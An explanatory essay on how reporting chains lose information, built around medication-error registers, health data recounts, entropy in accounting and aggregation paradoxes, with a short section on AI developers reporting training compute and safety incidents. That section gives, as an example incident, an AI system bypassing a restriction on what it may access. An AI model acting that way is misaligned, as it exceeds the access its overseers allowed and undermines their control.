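# Information loss in aggregated self-reported data and how audits detect it

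## Source records, summaries and self-reports

Aggregated self-reported data are figures that an organisation compiles about its own activity by counting, adding or averaging its own records. Hospitals report medication errors this way, police forces report crimes, employers report injuries, and companies that develop AI systems have begun to report how much computation they use and what has gone wrong with their models. Recipients normally see only the figure. The records behind it contain far more detail, such as names, times, causes and sometimes a page of prose, and some of this is lost each time someone summarises them. In an audit, someone else tries to check the figure against the records or against evidence from outside the organisation.

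### One medication error on its way up

Take an invented case. At ten past ten on the night of 10 March, a nurse on a surgical ward gives a patient 10 mg of oral morphine. The doctor had ordered 5 mg. Two bottles of different strengths stand side by side in the drug cupboard, and the nurse has picked up the stronger one. The patient becomes very drowsy, the nurse watches his breathing for some hours, and by morning he is well. She writes a line in the ward's incident register with ten fields, a field being one attribute of the event: date, time, ward, patient, drug, dose ordered, dose given, her own name, degree of harm, and a short account of how it happened. (Real forms can be longer. LOINC's *Patient Safety Event Report*, a coded version of a US hospital form for medication events, has 31 questions.)

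At the end of the month, the hospital's quality office uses the registers from all its wards to fill in a form for the regional health office. The form has a row for each type of event and a column for each grade of harm. The morphine error is now one of 4 low-harm medication errors, out of 14 medication errors in all. The regional office then makes a quarterly table with a row for each hospital but no grades of harm, so an error that made a patient drowsy counts the same as one that killed a patient. The ministry adds up the regions and quarters and publishes a number for the year.

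| Level | Fields that remain | Figure that includes the error |
|---|---|---|
| Ward register | all ten | one line |
| Hospital's monthly form | month, hospital, type of event, harm | 4 with low harm, out of 14 |
| Regional quarterly table | quarter, hospital, type of event | 41 |
| National annual total | year, type of event | 19,800 |

Suppose that six of the 14 errors in March were mix-ups between the same two bottles. Anyone who read the registers together would probably notice and move one of the bottles. The monthly form shows 14 errors whether six of them were such mix-ups or none were, so the pattern can't be recovered from the 14, let alone from the 19,800.

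The register line is a source record, the first lasting record of a single event or transaction. WHO's *Data quality review* (2020), a toolkit for checking the figures that health facilities report, uses "source documents" to mean much the same thing and gives registers, tally sheets and patient files as examples. The glossary of the clinical-trial guideline ICH E6(R3), as reproduced by ACRP, an association of clinical researchers, has a broader definition that includes certified copies and data from automated instruments such as wearable sensors. Source records differ a lot in how much information they hold. A tally sheet has one pen stroke for each event, so an auditor can recount the strokes but learn almost nothing else.

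The 14 on the monthly form is an aggregate, a count, sum or average that stands in for many source records. Its split into grades of harm is a disaggregation, a breakdown of a total by one or more fields. The ward, the quality office, the regional office and the ministry form a reporting chain, the sequence of offices or systems that summarise records on their way to the final recipient. A chain can fork, so that one event is counted in several totals under several sets of definitions. The Institute of Medicine's *Patient Safety* (2004) describes a serious drug reaction in a New York hospital for which the clinician would file one report inside the hospital and a second with the state health department, and might volunteer a third to a federal agency.

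A self-report is a figure or statement that comes from the organisation it describes. All the numbers in the table are ultimately self-reports. The last one carries the ministry's name, but nobody from the ministry has looked at the ward.

Real chains can lose fields at different steps from the invented one. Hospitals in England send individual records, including free text, to the national body (NHS England, *Overview of patient safety event recording systems*), so most of the detail is lost when that body publishes. NHS England's *Patient Safety Event Data Quarterly Publication* (2026) covers 829,300 events recorded between January and March 2026, of which 804,069 were incidents in which something went wrong or could have. One table sorts incidents into five grades of physical harm. Where an incident affected several patients, the analysts kept only the highest grade, so an error that killed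 one patient and slightly hurt three others appears once, under "fatal". Another breakdown is by service area. The publication does not cross-tabulate the two, so a reader cannot find out from it how many of the fatal incidents happened in maternity care.

### Three faults behind the same low number

The March form shows 14 medication errors. If the staff actually made 20, the other six could be missing for quite different reasons.

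The six missing errors may never have been recorded. A nurse might not have noticed that she had the wrong bottle, or might have noticed but had no time to fill in the register. In that case, the registers contain 14 lines and the form counts them correctly. Alternatively, the registers contain 20 lines and the quality office lost six when summarising them, because a page from the night shift was missing or because six lines had no grade of harm and the form had no column for "unknown". Or the office counted 20 and a manager knowingly wrote 14 because the hospital would face an inspection at 15.

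The regional office receives a 14 each time. A recount of the registers turns up 20 lines if the office lost six, and also if the manager lied, but it does not by itself separate a careless clerk from a dishonest manager. For that an auditor needs evidence about intent, such as an earlier draft with the right number in it. If nobody recorded the six errors, the recount gives 14 against 14. That is a perfect match, and an auditor who stops there will approve a figure that is 30% too low. (A manager who also tears pages out of the register gets the same perfect match.)

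Unrecorded events can be by far the largest of these losses. Li, Badgery-Parker and colleagues, in *Paediatric medication incident reporting* (2024), compared incident reports at two Australian children's hospitals with errors that researchers identified independently. Observers watched staff give 5,137 doses and recorded 2,883 errors, 144 of them associated with actual harm to a child. None of these errors had an incident report. The researchers also reviewed the medication charts of 7,785 patient records and found 11,302 prescribing errors, of which 36 had a report. Data from two hospitals can't establish a rate for hospitals in general, but they suggest that unwillingness to report is only part of the problem, since staff had detected only 580 of 2,224 potentially serious prescribing errors and could not have reported the others.

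Epidemiologists use different terms for information lost before and after an event comes to the attention of professionals. *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* uses "under-ascertainment" for infections in people who never seek care, and "underreporting" for those in people who do seek care but whose cases the surveillance system fails to capture.

When a summary loses information, the loss often looks like tidying. The statistician David Hand, in *Statistical challenges of administrative and transaction data* (2018), distinguishes records with some fields missing from records that are missing altogether. The first kind easily becomes the second when someone deletes incomplete records. Hand routinely asks his data suppliers how they handled missing values, and it is not uncommon for them to have deleted every incomplete record without thinking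 to mention it. Such deletion does little damage when the analyst discloses it. NHS England removed 64,223 incidents from its harm table because the number of patients affected was unknown, but it reported the count and said that these incidents probably involved no patients, so a reader who disagrees can add them back.

Hand cites Campbell's law, which says that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. This pressure can distort data without anyone falsifying it. Hand gives the example of public crime maps built on police records. Research by a British insurer suggested that large numbers of people were not reporting crimes because they feared a bad map would lower the price of their house. Those crimes would be missing from the source records even if the police counted the records honestly.

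A low figure is weak evidence of anything until someone has checked the records behind it. NHS England warns that a low rate of recorded incidents may mean under-recording and a high rate may mean a more open culture. Among its acute hospital trusts, the rate ranged from 9 to 124 incidents per 1,000 bed days, and the published figures are not enough to determine how much of that range comes from differences in safety and how much from differences in openness about incidents.

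### Why organisations summarise

Summaries are still useful. A count is better than a stack of registers for checking whether the hospital had more medication errors in March than in February. The figure of 14 is adequate for that comparison, but it can't be used to find the bottles. Hand makes the general point that the quality of data depends on how well they suit a particular use, not on the data alone.

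The most common reason for leaving detail out of a reporting form is that every additional field takes up a nurse's time. AHRQ (2024), the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, publishes standard forms for reporting safety events. It made the second version of its hospital form smaller than the first to reduce the burden of reporting, and marked a core set of fields that providers must pass on for national aggregation. The Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000) had already argued that organisations' data cannot be combined without consistent definitions, and that a standard format reduces the work for those that operate in several states.

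Standard fields have a price of their own. AHRQ separates structured data, which analysts can add up across hospitals, from narrative data, which they cannot, though it is the narrative that has the detail people need to understand an event locally. The two bottles were in the nurse's written account, so they were never likely to travel. (Software that sorts free text may be weakening this constraint, but somebody still has to choose the categories.)

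Summaries are also useful because no minister will read 829,300 records, and one who tried would remember a few vivid cases without learning how common they were.

Privacy is a stronger reason than it may seem, since removing a name is often not enough to hide someone's identity. Neighbours can recognise a 71-year-old man from his age, his surgical ward and the night he was there. NHS England's *Learn from Patient Safety Events (LFPSE) Service*, a page of answers for users of the national recording system, describes software that removes identifying details from the main free-text fields, with human data officers as a last check.

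Secrecy can also be legitimate. American healthcare providers send their safety reports to specialist organisations on a privileged and confidential basis, under a statute that AHRQ helps to administer, and many would presumably write less frankly without that protection. Companies have trade secrets to protect. But an organisation can just as easily use privacy or secrecy to hide problems, and an outsider who has only the summary cannot tell why the records were withheld.

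### Training compute and safety incidents

Two quantities that AI developers report fit the same pattern. One is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training means adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the training data well. Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. (FLOP is an amount, whereas FLOP per second measures a chip's speed.) A large training run can take 10^25 FLOP. One chip doing 10^15 operations a second would need 10^10 seconds, or a little over 300 years, so developers run thousands of chips in parallel. The source records are job logs from the software that manages the chips, and they list which program ran on which chips and for how long. The developer reports one number, which on its own does not show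 whether abandoned runs and preliminary experiments were included.

A safety incident is an occasion on which an AI system caused harm or did something dangerous, such as bypassing a restriction on what it may access. The exact definition depends on the law or policy under which the developer reports. The source record is usually a transcript, which contains the system's instructions, outputs and actions from one run and, where the developer keeps it, its written reasoning. An incident report may reduce hundreds of pages of transcript to a paragraph, or just add one to a count. A nurse on the ward has to decide to write a line in the register, but a computer stores transcripts automatically if the developer has set it up to do so. An incident can therefore be recorded in full without anyone having recognised it as one. The situation was similar in the Australian hospitals, where researchers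 found thousands of prescribing errors in charts that the staff already had.

### Who receives the reports, and why they rarely see the records

The recipients are mostly bodies that have to make decisions, such as ministries that plan services, regulators, insurers, company boards, and funders. The funders include the Global Fund and Gavi, the vaccine alliance, which both worked with WHO on its toolkit. The public is usually the last to receive the information and gets the least detailed version.

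There are too many records for national reviewers to read most of them. According to NHS England's *Reviewing patient safety events and developing advice and guidance*, clinicians in the national team review around 32,000 records a year. The main national system takes in about 3 million, so the team reads roughly 1% of them, though the exact share is uncertain because the team also draws on other sources. The team selects heavily for death and severe harm, so a morphine error with low harm would most likely go unread, even in a country where the full record reaches the national database.

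Law is another barrier. Chile's national statistics institute has a legal mandate to request administrative data, the records that public bodies keep to run their services. But *Re-using Administrative Data for Statistics*, a set of five country studies for the United Nations, reports that the institute's requests for personal information often conflict with confidentiality rules. A regulator that asks a company for its job logs can expect the company to make a similar argument about trade secrets.

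Many recipients do not question the data they are sent. The UK Statistics Authority, quoted by Hand, was surprised by how many producers of statistics assumed they could rely on administrative data "with little challenge". WHO reports that about 40% of countries show no clear evidence of having followed a quality-assurance process for the health-facility data they publish. A ministry can do some checks without visiting facilities, such as looking for facilities that sent no form or for implausible jumps in monthly totals. According to WHO, checking whether the numbers are accurate requires going to the facility and comparing them with the registers, which are kept by the people who wrote the report.

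## How information is lost on the way up, and how to measure the loss

The ministry's figure of 19,800 medication errors is what remains after many small omissions, most of which look harmless to the person who makes them. These omissions have different causes, so a remedy for one may not fix another. For example, a longer form on the ward doesn't help if the regional office drops the extra fields.

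### From the ward's form to the minister's desk

A form can only collect what it has boxes for. If the ward's register has no box for where a drug was stored, the nurse may or may not mention storage in her account, and nobody can later count the errors that involved it. The hospital's monthly form then merges categories. If it has a single row for "wrong dose", overdoses and underdoses are counted together, although an overdose may point to confusing labels and an underdose to a shortage of stock. Police records have a similar problem. McLennan (2018), in *Data quality issues in administrative data*, explains that many police forces in England and Wales have their own codes for types of crime, so a researcher who wants to compare forces has to convert the local codes into national ones. When two local codes convert to the same national code, nobody can tell from the national code which local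 one was recorded.

Many forms also have a reporting threshold, as laws on AI incidents do. The hospital might report only errors that needed extra monitoring or treatment. If nurses picked up the wrong bottle thirty times and caught the mistake in time on all but one occasion, the hospital would report one error, and only the ward's staff would know about the other twenty-nine warnings.

Counting rules also remove information. A patient who gets too much morphine and then falls out of bed has suffered a medication error and a fall, but a form that allows one item per event records only the one ranked more serious. The number of falls is then too low even if every ward has followed the rules. American crime statistics long had a "hierarchy rule" of this kind.

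When a nurse reports giving the wrong dose because of where the bottles were kept, coding reduces the account to something like "wrong dose, staff error". A mistake made by a tired nurse at the end of a double shift could get the same code, so the coded data can't show whether the remedy is to move the bottles or to give staff more rest.

Someone then removes names and patient numbers. This protects people's privacy but also removes the links between records. If one man suffers three errors on three wards because his allergy note is missing, the quality office sees three unrelated records. The office also can't tell when the ward and the pharmacy have each recorded the same error, so removing identifiers can inflate the total.

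A missing form is easy to overlook because the quality office's spreadsheet adds up an empty cell as if it held a zero. If nine wards report a total of 14 errors and a tenth sends no form, the average is 1.6 per reporting ward. If a clerk fills the blank with a 0, the average falls to 1.4, and the hospital looks slightly safer because one ward didn't report.

Privacy rules can remove detail when data is published. *Managing the risk of disclosure*, an Australian government guide to publishing tables, describes a common rule that treats a cell as unsafe if it has fewer than a set number of contributors, often 3, 5 or 10. Suppose the hospital wants to publish its 14 errors as 9 with no harm, 4 with low harm and 1 with severe harm, and its threshold is 3. If it hides only the 1, anyone can recover that number by subtracting 9 and 4 from 14, so the hospital has to hide a second cell. If it chooses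 the 4, readers learn only that the two hidden cells add up to 5. Another method rounds every number, including the totals, to a multiple of 3, and the severe case may then appear as a 0. Because severe cases are usually rare, these methods tend to hide or distort the cells that a safety regulator most wants to see.

People also decide what is worth passing on. The regional director may tell the ministry about a failed computer system and leave out the bottles because she considers them a local matter. If forty directors each make that reasonable judgement, the ministry never learns that forty regions have the same problem. Limited time also forces everyone to leave some things out. Nautilus Institute's *Gatekeepers, Intermediaries, and the Attention Deficit* cites the economist Anthony Downs's rule that the longer the messages are, the fewer people an official can hear from. A director with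 time for 40 pages can read one page from each of 40 hospitals or ten pages from each of four.

### Drawing a field-survival table

To find where each field is lost, an auditor can draw a field-survival table. The rows are the fields of the source record, including any fact that people regularly put in the free text, and the columns are the levels of the reporting chain. Each cell shows what someone with only that level's figures could still learn about that field for a single event, which may be the exact value, a coarser one such as the month, or nothing. It is better to fill in the table by following a few real records all the way up than by reading blank forms, since a form may have a column that nobody completes.

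DHIS2, a software system that governments use for health data, holds individual records in one part, called Tracker, and totals in another. Its documentation, *Integrating tracker and aggregate data*, describes step by step how those records become totals. An administrator writes a "program indicator", which is a rule for counting one kind of event, and links it to a line of the monthly report, typically broken down by age and sex. A scheduled job then counts the records, perhaps every night, and writes the totals into the national system.

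Suppose a country handles childhood vaccination this way, and its ministry publishes a yearly table by vaccine and sex. The record's fields and the yearly table are invented, but the monthly column follows DHIS2's typical set-up.

| Field | Individual record | Clinic's monthly total | National yearly table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child's identity number | exact | lost | lost |
| Date of vaccination | day | month | year |
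| Clinic | exact | exact | lost |
| Vaccine, and whether first or second dose | exact | exact | vaccine only |
| Age | date of birth | age group | lost |
| Sex | exact | exact | exact |
| Vaccine batch | exact | lost | lost |
| Nurse's note | full text | lost | lost |

If the manufacturer recalls a batch, the clinic can use the individual records, but not the monthly totals, to find the children who received it. Without identity numbers, the clinic also can't tell from the totals how many children failed to return for a second dose. A clinic that gave 900 first doses and 800 second doses in May may have lost track of 100 children or far more, because the children who came for a second dose in May are not the ones who had their first dose that month.

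Aggregated data can include two fields without showing how they relate. NHS England's tables, for example, report harm and service area separately but not in combination. The auditor should therefore note which fields each level breaks down jointly. In DHIS2 up to version 41, an administrator had to define a separate indicator for each combination, so five age groups and two sexes needed ten indicators for every line of the report. Since version 42, one indicator can cover all the combinations.

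The table should also have a row for information about the report itself. When a clinic fills in a monthly form by hand, a user clicks a button to confirm that it is complete, and DHIS2 calculates completeness from these clicks. Totals from Tracker lack that confirmation. A script can mark a form as complete once it contains enough values, but it can't determine whether the clinic has entered all its patients. The conversion can also leave wrong totals in place. If a clinic's total was 3 and somebody corrects the records so that it should be 0, the next run does not remove the 3, which DHIS2 lists as a known limitation. The national office is unlikely to notice, since only fairly large or systematic errors in individual records remain visible in totals.

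### Counting the possibilities

A field-survival table does not quantify the loss. To do that, we can treat a summary as a function f that takes a set of records r and returns a figure f(r). The function is many-to-one, because different sets of records give the same figure. For the March form, f(r) = 14 whether r contains six bottle mix-ups or none. If another set of records s has f(s) = f(r), then g(f(s)) = g(f(r)) for any later calculation g, so the regional office will get the same result for both sets however it processes the 14.

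The general form of this in information theory is the data-processing inequality. Let I(X;Y) be the mutual information between X and Y, the average number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If X is the records, Y is a summary of them, and Z is anything that somebody works out from Y alone, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). The inequality doesn't cover conclusions that also draw on other sources. An analyst who knows other hospitals well may make a good guess at how many of the 14 errors were bottle mix-ups, but that information comes from the other hospitals.

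If a hospital sorts 12 incidents by severity (low, moderate or severe) and setting (ward or clinic), the resulting table has six cells. A reader who knows only the total has to consider every way of filling those cells with whole numbers that add up to 12, zeros allowed. Each way corresponds to a row of 12 dots and five dividers, where the dividers split the dots into the six cell counts. Choosing which 5 of the 17 positions hold dividers fixes the table, so there are C(17,5) = 6,188 possible tables.

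Now the hospital also publishes its totals by severity (6 low, 4 moderate, 2 severe) and by setting (7 on wards, 5 in clinics). Subtracting the ward figures from the severity totals gives the clinic figures, so we only need to count the possible ward figures. The wards can have had 0 to 4 moderate incidents and 0 to 2 severe ones, which makes 15 combinations, and the rest of their 7 incidents must be low-severity. The combination with no moderate or severe incidents is impossible because it would need 7 low-severity incidents and there were only 6, so 14 tables fit the published totals.

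If all tables are equally likely, the remaining uncertainty in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of tables. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the possibilities.

| What the reader knows | Tables that fit | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|
| Total only | 6,188 | 12.6 bits |
| Setting totals | 756 | 9.6 bits |
| Severity totals | 105 | 6.7 bits |
| Severity and setting totals | 14 | 3.8 bits |
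| Full table | 1 | 0 bits |

Five published subtotals remove 8.8 of the 12.6 bits of uncertainty, which seems a large share, but 14 tables are still possible. The two severe incidents happened in the same setting in nine of those tables and in different settings in the other five, so the subtotals don't settle a question that a safety manager would probably want answered.

The assumption that all tables are equally likely is convenient but usually false. It makes a table with all 12 incidents in one cell as likely as a table with two in each. If each incident is instead equally likely to land in any of the six cells, independently of the others, the table with two in each is 7,484,400 times as likely as one with all 12 in a given cell, because there are that many ways to produce the first and only one way to produce the second. The uncertainty left by the bare total then falls from 12.6 to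 11.1 bits. If severity is unrelated to setting, the probabilities of the final 14 tables range from 0.25% to 23%. Real incidents cluster, so this second assumption is also wrong, and an auditor who knows the hospital would use different probabilities again. The numbers are most useful for comparing two report designs under the same assumption.

Assuming equal probabilities also hides the fact that some distinctions matter more than others. The calculation starts from a table of six cells that never contained the bottles, so the figure in bits does not include their loss.

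### Entropy in accounting

A balance sheet reduces thousands of transactions to a few lines, so accountants have long had to decide how much detail to merge. In the 1960s Henri Theil and Baruch Lev applied entropy to this decision, using the measure of average uncertainty from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. If the items on a balance sheet have shares p₁, …, pₙ of the total, their entropy is H = Σ pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ). It is zero when one item makes up the whole total and highest when all items are equal.

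*The aggregation problem in financial statements* (Lev, 1968) took this approach to merging items. *Accounting and Information Theory* (2022), an online summary of the method, gives the loss from merging a pair S as H − H′ = P_S·H_S, where H and H′ are the entropies before and after the merge, P_S is the pair's combined share of the total, and H_S is the entropy of the split within the pair. Take a company whose assets are 50% plant, 30% stock, 10% cash and 10% securities. Its entropy is 1.69 bits. Merging cash with securities loses 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 bits, while merging plant with stock loses 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 bits. The accountant first merges the pair that loses the least information and continues until the total loss reaches a limit set in advance. Publishing the limit gives readers some idea of how much detail is missing.

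Using this formula on safety data could do harm, because it depends only on the relative sizes of the categories. Suppose there are 100 medication incidents, made up of 50 late doses, 49 early doses and 1 fatal overdose. Merging the late doses with the early doses loses 0.99 bits, while merging the fatal overdose with the early doses loses only 0.07 bits. An analyst who followed the formula would hide the death and preserve the difference between late and early. The method does require someone to decide beforehand which pairs may be merged, and for incident data that decision matters much more than the arithmetic.

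Theil's *On the use of Information Theory Concepts* (1969) measures changes in shares. According to Liang's *Three Entropy Measures of Double-Entry Bookkeeping Graph Classification Structure* (2026), Theil compared last year's shares p with this year's shares q by calculating I = Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ). If wrong doses go from 50% to 75% of all medication errors, I is 0.19 bits (with base-2 logarithms). If no share changes, I is zero. A zero can mislead an auditor, because shares also stay the same when every item shrinks in proportion. If every ward left out 30% of its errors in every category, H and I would be the same as if the reports were complete.

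There is some evidence that entropy captures something useful in company accounts. Li, Liang and Zhang (2024), in *Revisiting Accounting Entropy*, calculated entropy-based statistics from the balance sheets of a large sample of listed US firms. The statistics were associated with existing indirect measures of how much information there is about a firm, and they predicted how financial analysts behave. Entropy is less suited to incident reports because it does worst on the rarest items, which in those reports are often the most important.

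### Working back from accounts to transactions

In *Inferring Transactions from Financial Statements*, Arya, Fellingham and colleagues (2000) asked what a reader of the accounts can infer about the transactions behind them. Their example has seven kinds of transaction and six accounts. Double-entry bookkeeping records every transaction as a plus in one account and a minus in another, so the whole process can be written as the matrix equation Ay = x. The vector y lists the seven amounts, x lists the six changes in the accounts, and the matrix A shows which accounts each transaction affects.

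In the example, cash falls by 8, inventory rises by 4 and plant rises by 6. Sales are 10, the cost of goods sold is 5, and general expenses are 3. Sales and the cost of goods sold each come from a single kind of transaction, so the reader knows those two transaction amounts exactly, but not the other five. Purchases increase plant and depreciation reduces it, so a rise of 6 could mean purchases of 6 and no depreciation, or purchases of 10 and depreciation of 4. If no amount can be negative, plant purchases could be anything from 6 to 18.

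Some changes in the firm's transactions would leave every account balance the same. This would happen if the firm had spent one dollar more on plant and one dollar less on inventory, then charged an extra dollar of depreciation to inventory. The set of all such changes is called the nullspace of A, and in this example it has two independent directions. The accounts provide no evidence about movement in those directions, so a reader has to rely on what she believed before. If she had expected plant purchases of 9, her best guess after reading the accounts is 9.25, because she corrects only the part of her expectations that contradicted them.

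Another total helps only if the reader couldn't have calculated it from the others. If she learns that total depreciation was 4, she can work out that plant purchases were 10, and the nullspace shrinks to one direction. But a hospital that already reports 12 incidents, 6 of them low severity and 4 moderate, reveals nothing new by adding that 2 were severe. A regulator negotiating for one more line in a report should therefore ask for one that rules out possibilities the existing lines leave open.

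### Losses at each level of a hierarchy

All these summaries follow fixed rules, but officials use their judgement about what to report. Downs (1964), in *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, argued that officials inevitably distort the information they pass to their superiors, and that the distortions often accumulate as the number of levels rises. According to Econlib's *Inside Leviathan*, supervisors in a bureaucracy have no clear measure of performance and promote people partly for flattery and popularity, and the economist Gordon Tullock argued that employees have an incentive to carry out their supervisors' wishes. Such officials have a reason to leave out bad news.

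If every official passes on a share s of the information they receive, and there are k handovers, then a share sᵏ reaches the top. A hierarchy of seven levels has six handovers, so if each official passes on half, 1/64 of the information reaches the top, or about 1.6%.

The share of information that reaches the top depends heavily on s, the share officials pass on at each handover. Light's *Thickening Government* reports that President Kennedy's most senior appointees in 1960 came in four layers and that the number of layers had tripled by 1992, which raised the number of handovers from 3 to 11. If officials pass on 90% each time, the share that reaches the top falls from 73% to 31%. If they pass on 50%, it falls from 12.5% to 0.05%. Both values of s are assumptions, and the 1992 results differ by a factor of more than 600.

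The levels also probably don't all pass on the same share. Suppose three officials in a chain pass on 90%, 90% and 30% of what they receive. Using the average of 70% gives an estimate of 0.7³ = 34%, but only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 24% gets through. When the shares differ, using their average always overestimates how much gets through, because shares with a given average have the largest product when they are equal.

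Independence is the weakest assumption. Multiplying the shares only makes sense if the fifth official is as likely to drop an incident that four others have forwarded as any other incident. Suppose instead that all six officials apply the same test, such as whether the patient needed treatment, and half of the incidents pass it. The other five then forward everything the first one does, and 50% of incidents reach the top rather than 1.6%. Conflicting tests have the opposite effect. If one official forwards only problems that are expensive to fix and the next forwards only those that are cheap to fix, none reach the top.

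Downs expected the picture at the top to be too optimistic, which suggests that officials do share a test of whether news is welcome. The loss would then be smaller than 1/64 implies, but more misleading, because most of the missing information would be bad news. He also thought top officials need redundant channels, and ways to bypass the middle levels, to check on the official route. An auditor who goes straight to the ward's register is using such a bypass. With s at one half, a channel with one handover delivers 32 times as much information as one with six.

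Evidence from real bureaucracies shows that officials are often poorly informed, but not where the information was lost. In *Hierarchy and Information*, Rogger and Somani compared public officials' beliefs with objective benchmark data and found that 49% were wrong by at least half of the benchmark. Briefings reduced the errors by a quarter of a standard deviation. These findings don't give a value for s. The formula may not apply at all to a chain that runs on software, since a system like DHIS2 can drop most of the fields in a single conversion and very few after that.

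### Correct totals and false conclusions

Conclusions about individuals can be wrong when they are drawn from group totals. The sociologist William Robinson showed this in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), using the 1930 US census. Across states, the correlation between the percentage of residents born abroad and the percentage who could not read was −0.53, on a scale from −1 to +1, so states with a larger share of immigrants tended to have less illiteracy. Among individuals, the correlation was +0.12, so immigrants were slightly more likely to be illiterate than other people. The results differed because immigrants had tended to settle in states where the native-born population was more literate.

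Robinson's state percentages omit the same kind of information as the subtotals for the 12 incidents. If 10% of a state's residents were born abroad and 5% are illiterate, then anywhere from 0 to 50% of the foreign-born residents may be illiterate.

Totals can also reverse a comparison. Here are two invented hospitals, each of which gave 10,000 doses:

| | North: errors / doses | South: errors / doses |
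|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 160 / 8,000 (2.0%) | 50 / 2,000 (2.5%) |
| General wards | 10 / 2,000 (0.5%) | 80 / 8,000 (1.0%) |
| Whole hospital | 170 / 10,000 (1.7%) | 130 / 10,000 (1.3%) |

North has the lower error rate both in intensive care and on general wards, but its overall rate is higher because 80% of its doses are given in intensive care, where errors are more common at both hospitals. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. A recount of the registers would confirm every number, but an inspector who has only the bottom row will probably visit the wrong hospital.

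The finer breakdown is not always the right one. If errors on North's general wards sent many of its patients to intensive care, comparing each type of ward separately would hide some of the harm, and the overall rate might be fairer. To find out, the inspector would need records that still have patient identifiers, so that patients' moves between wards can be traced.

### When a summary is enough

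Losing information in a short report does no harm if nobody needs that information. Statisticians call a summary sufficient for a question if, once the summary is known, the full records hold no further evidence about the answer. For example, if every dose carries the same probability of an error and errors are independent, the number of errors and the number of doses are sufficient for estimating that probability, and the names and times add nothing.

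Arya and colleagues consider a reader who uses a firm's accounts to decide which of two types the firm belongs to. Coarser accounts serve this reader as well as finer ones if they retain all of the average difference between the types. McLennan similarly advises researchers using official data to ask whether the published totals are "sufficient for the analytical purpose". If they are, the totals may be the better choice, because they have often been through extra quality checks.

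This is a good argument for a regulator with one fixed question, but a summary is sufficient only under a particular model of how the events occur, and it often contains too little information to test that model. For example, six errors with the same two bottles are not independent, but a count alone would not show this.

It is also hard to know in advance which details will be relevant. Arya and colleagues give an example in which two types of firm differ, on average, only in how much inventory they buy (8 or 7). Based on the ordinary accounts, the probability that the firm is the type that buys more is 58%. Average depreciation is the same for both types, but learning that the firm's depreciation was 4 lowers the probability to 47%, so the best guess switches to the other type. The reader can infer from depreciation how much the firm spent on plant, and that changes the estimate of how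 much it spent on inventory.

Form designers face a harder version of this problem, since they have to choose the fields years before anyone asks the questions. Arya and colleagues prove that one set of accounts is at least as good as another for every decision only if the reader could work out the second set from the first. An organisation can work out any summary from its full source records, but from a summary it can work out only coarser versions of that summary. So a hospital that sends its region a single number should still keep the register. If the drug's manufacturer changes the label in June and someone asks whether mix-ups have become less common, the March register may hold the answer.

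## What administrative data show about lost and missing records

An old register is useful for an audit only if the clinic still has it and someone is willing to count its entries. Many of the published counts come from clinics in Africa and India, where staff write each visit in a paper register and send a weekly or monthly total to a district office. Auditors usually express the result as a verification factor, which is the number they recount divided by the number the clinic reported. A factor below 100% means the clinic reported more events than its registers contain, and a factor above 100% means it reported fewer.

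### Recounts of clinic registers

Sierra Leone rebuilt its disease surveillance after the Ebola outbreak of 2014–2016, and its health ministry sent out teams to check the new figures. *Institutionalized data quality assessments* (Njuguna, Vandi and colleagues, 2020) describes four rounds of checks between July 2016 and October 2018. The ministry chose facilities at random within each district, and the teams made 444 visits, mostly to small clinics. At each one they counted the confirmed malaria cases in the registers for the previous four weeks and compared them with the official database. They chose malaria because it is common in every district. They also collected data on measles, dysentery and acute flaccid paralysis (a possible sign of polio), but too few reports contained any cases, so the results can't show how well the system counts the rarer diseases whose outbreaks it is supposed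 to catch early.

In the last round, the registers and the database differed by only 32 cases out of almost 20,000.

| October 2018 | Cases in registers | Cases in database | Verification factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombali district | 1,785 | 1,558 | 114.6% |
| Port Loko district | 1,966 | 1,827 | 107.6% |
| Kenema district | 1,020 | 1,021 | 99.9% |
| Tonkolili district | 1,357 | 1,827 | 74.3% |
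| All 14 districts | 19,668 | 19,636 | 100.2% |

The total was nearly correct because large errors cancelled out. The database was short by 686 cases in eight districts and had 654 too many in the other six. Most of the excess came from Tonkolili. (Njuguna and colleagues call this under-reporting, but by their own definition it is over-reporting.) Without Tonkolili, the registers would have contained 2.8% more cases than the database. Errors also cancelled within districts, so the number of misreported cases was probably higher than the 1,340 this comparison shows. Only 56.3% of the weekly reports were within 5% of the register, and about one in five was wrong by more than 20%. A ministry could have used the total to order malaria drugs for all the clinics in the sample, but if it had divided them using the district figures, the clinics in Tonkolili would have received enough for 470 patients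 who weren't in their registers.

The teams also attributed the differences to counting errors in 358 of the 444 facilities (80.6%), missing registers in 47 (10.6%), reports that never reached the district office in 25 (5.6%), and reports that nobody had entered into the database in 24 (5.4%). These are percentages of facilities, not of cases. A clinic that miscounted by one patient has the same weight as one that lost a whole register, so we can't conclude that counting errors caused 80.6% of the loss. The share of facilities with counting errors rose from 73.4% in the first round to 86.2% in the last, but the share of accurate weekly reports also rose, from 36.8% to 56.3%, so the errors seem to have become smaller without becoming less common.

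Missing registers also make it harder to tell whether a report is too high or too low. If a clinic correctly reported 50 cases and has since lost one of its two registers, a recount might find only 30, and the report would look inflated.

O'Hagan, Marx and colleagues (2017), in *National Assessment of Data Quality and Associated Systems-Level Factors in Malawi*, tried to find the step at which errors entered Malawi's health data. They drew three districts at random from each of the five zones and visited 106 health centres and hospitals in July 2016, as well as 16 district health offices. They compared the national database with the facilities' registers and, separately, with the facilities' monthly reports held at the district offices. The table gives the median ratio for each service.

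| Service | Registers ÷ database | Monthly reports ÷ database |
|---|---|---|
| Women who completed four antenatal visits | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Positive HIV tests | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Contraceptive injections | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Respiratory infections in children under five | 0.73 | 1.00 |

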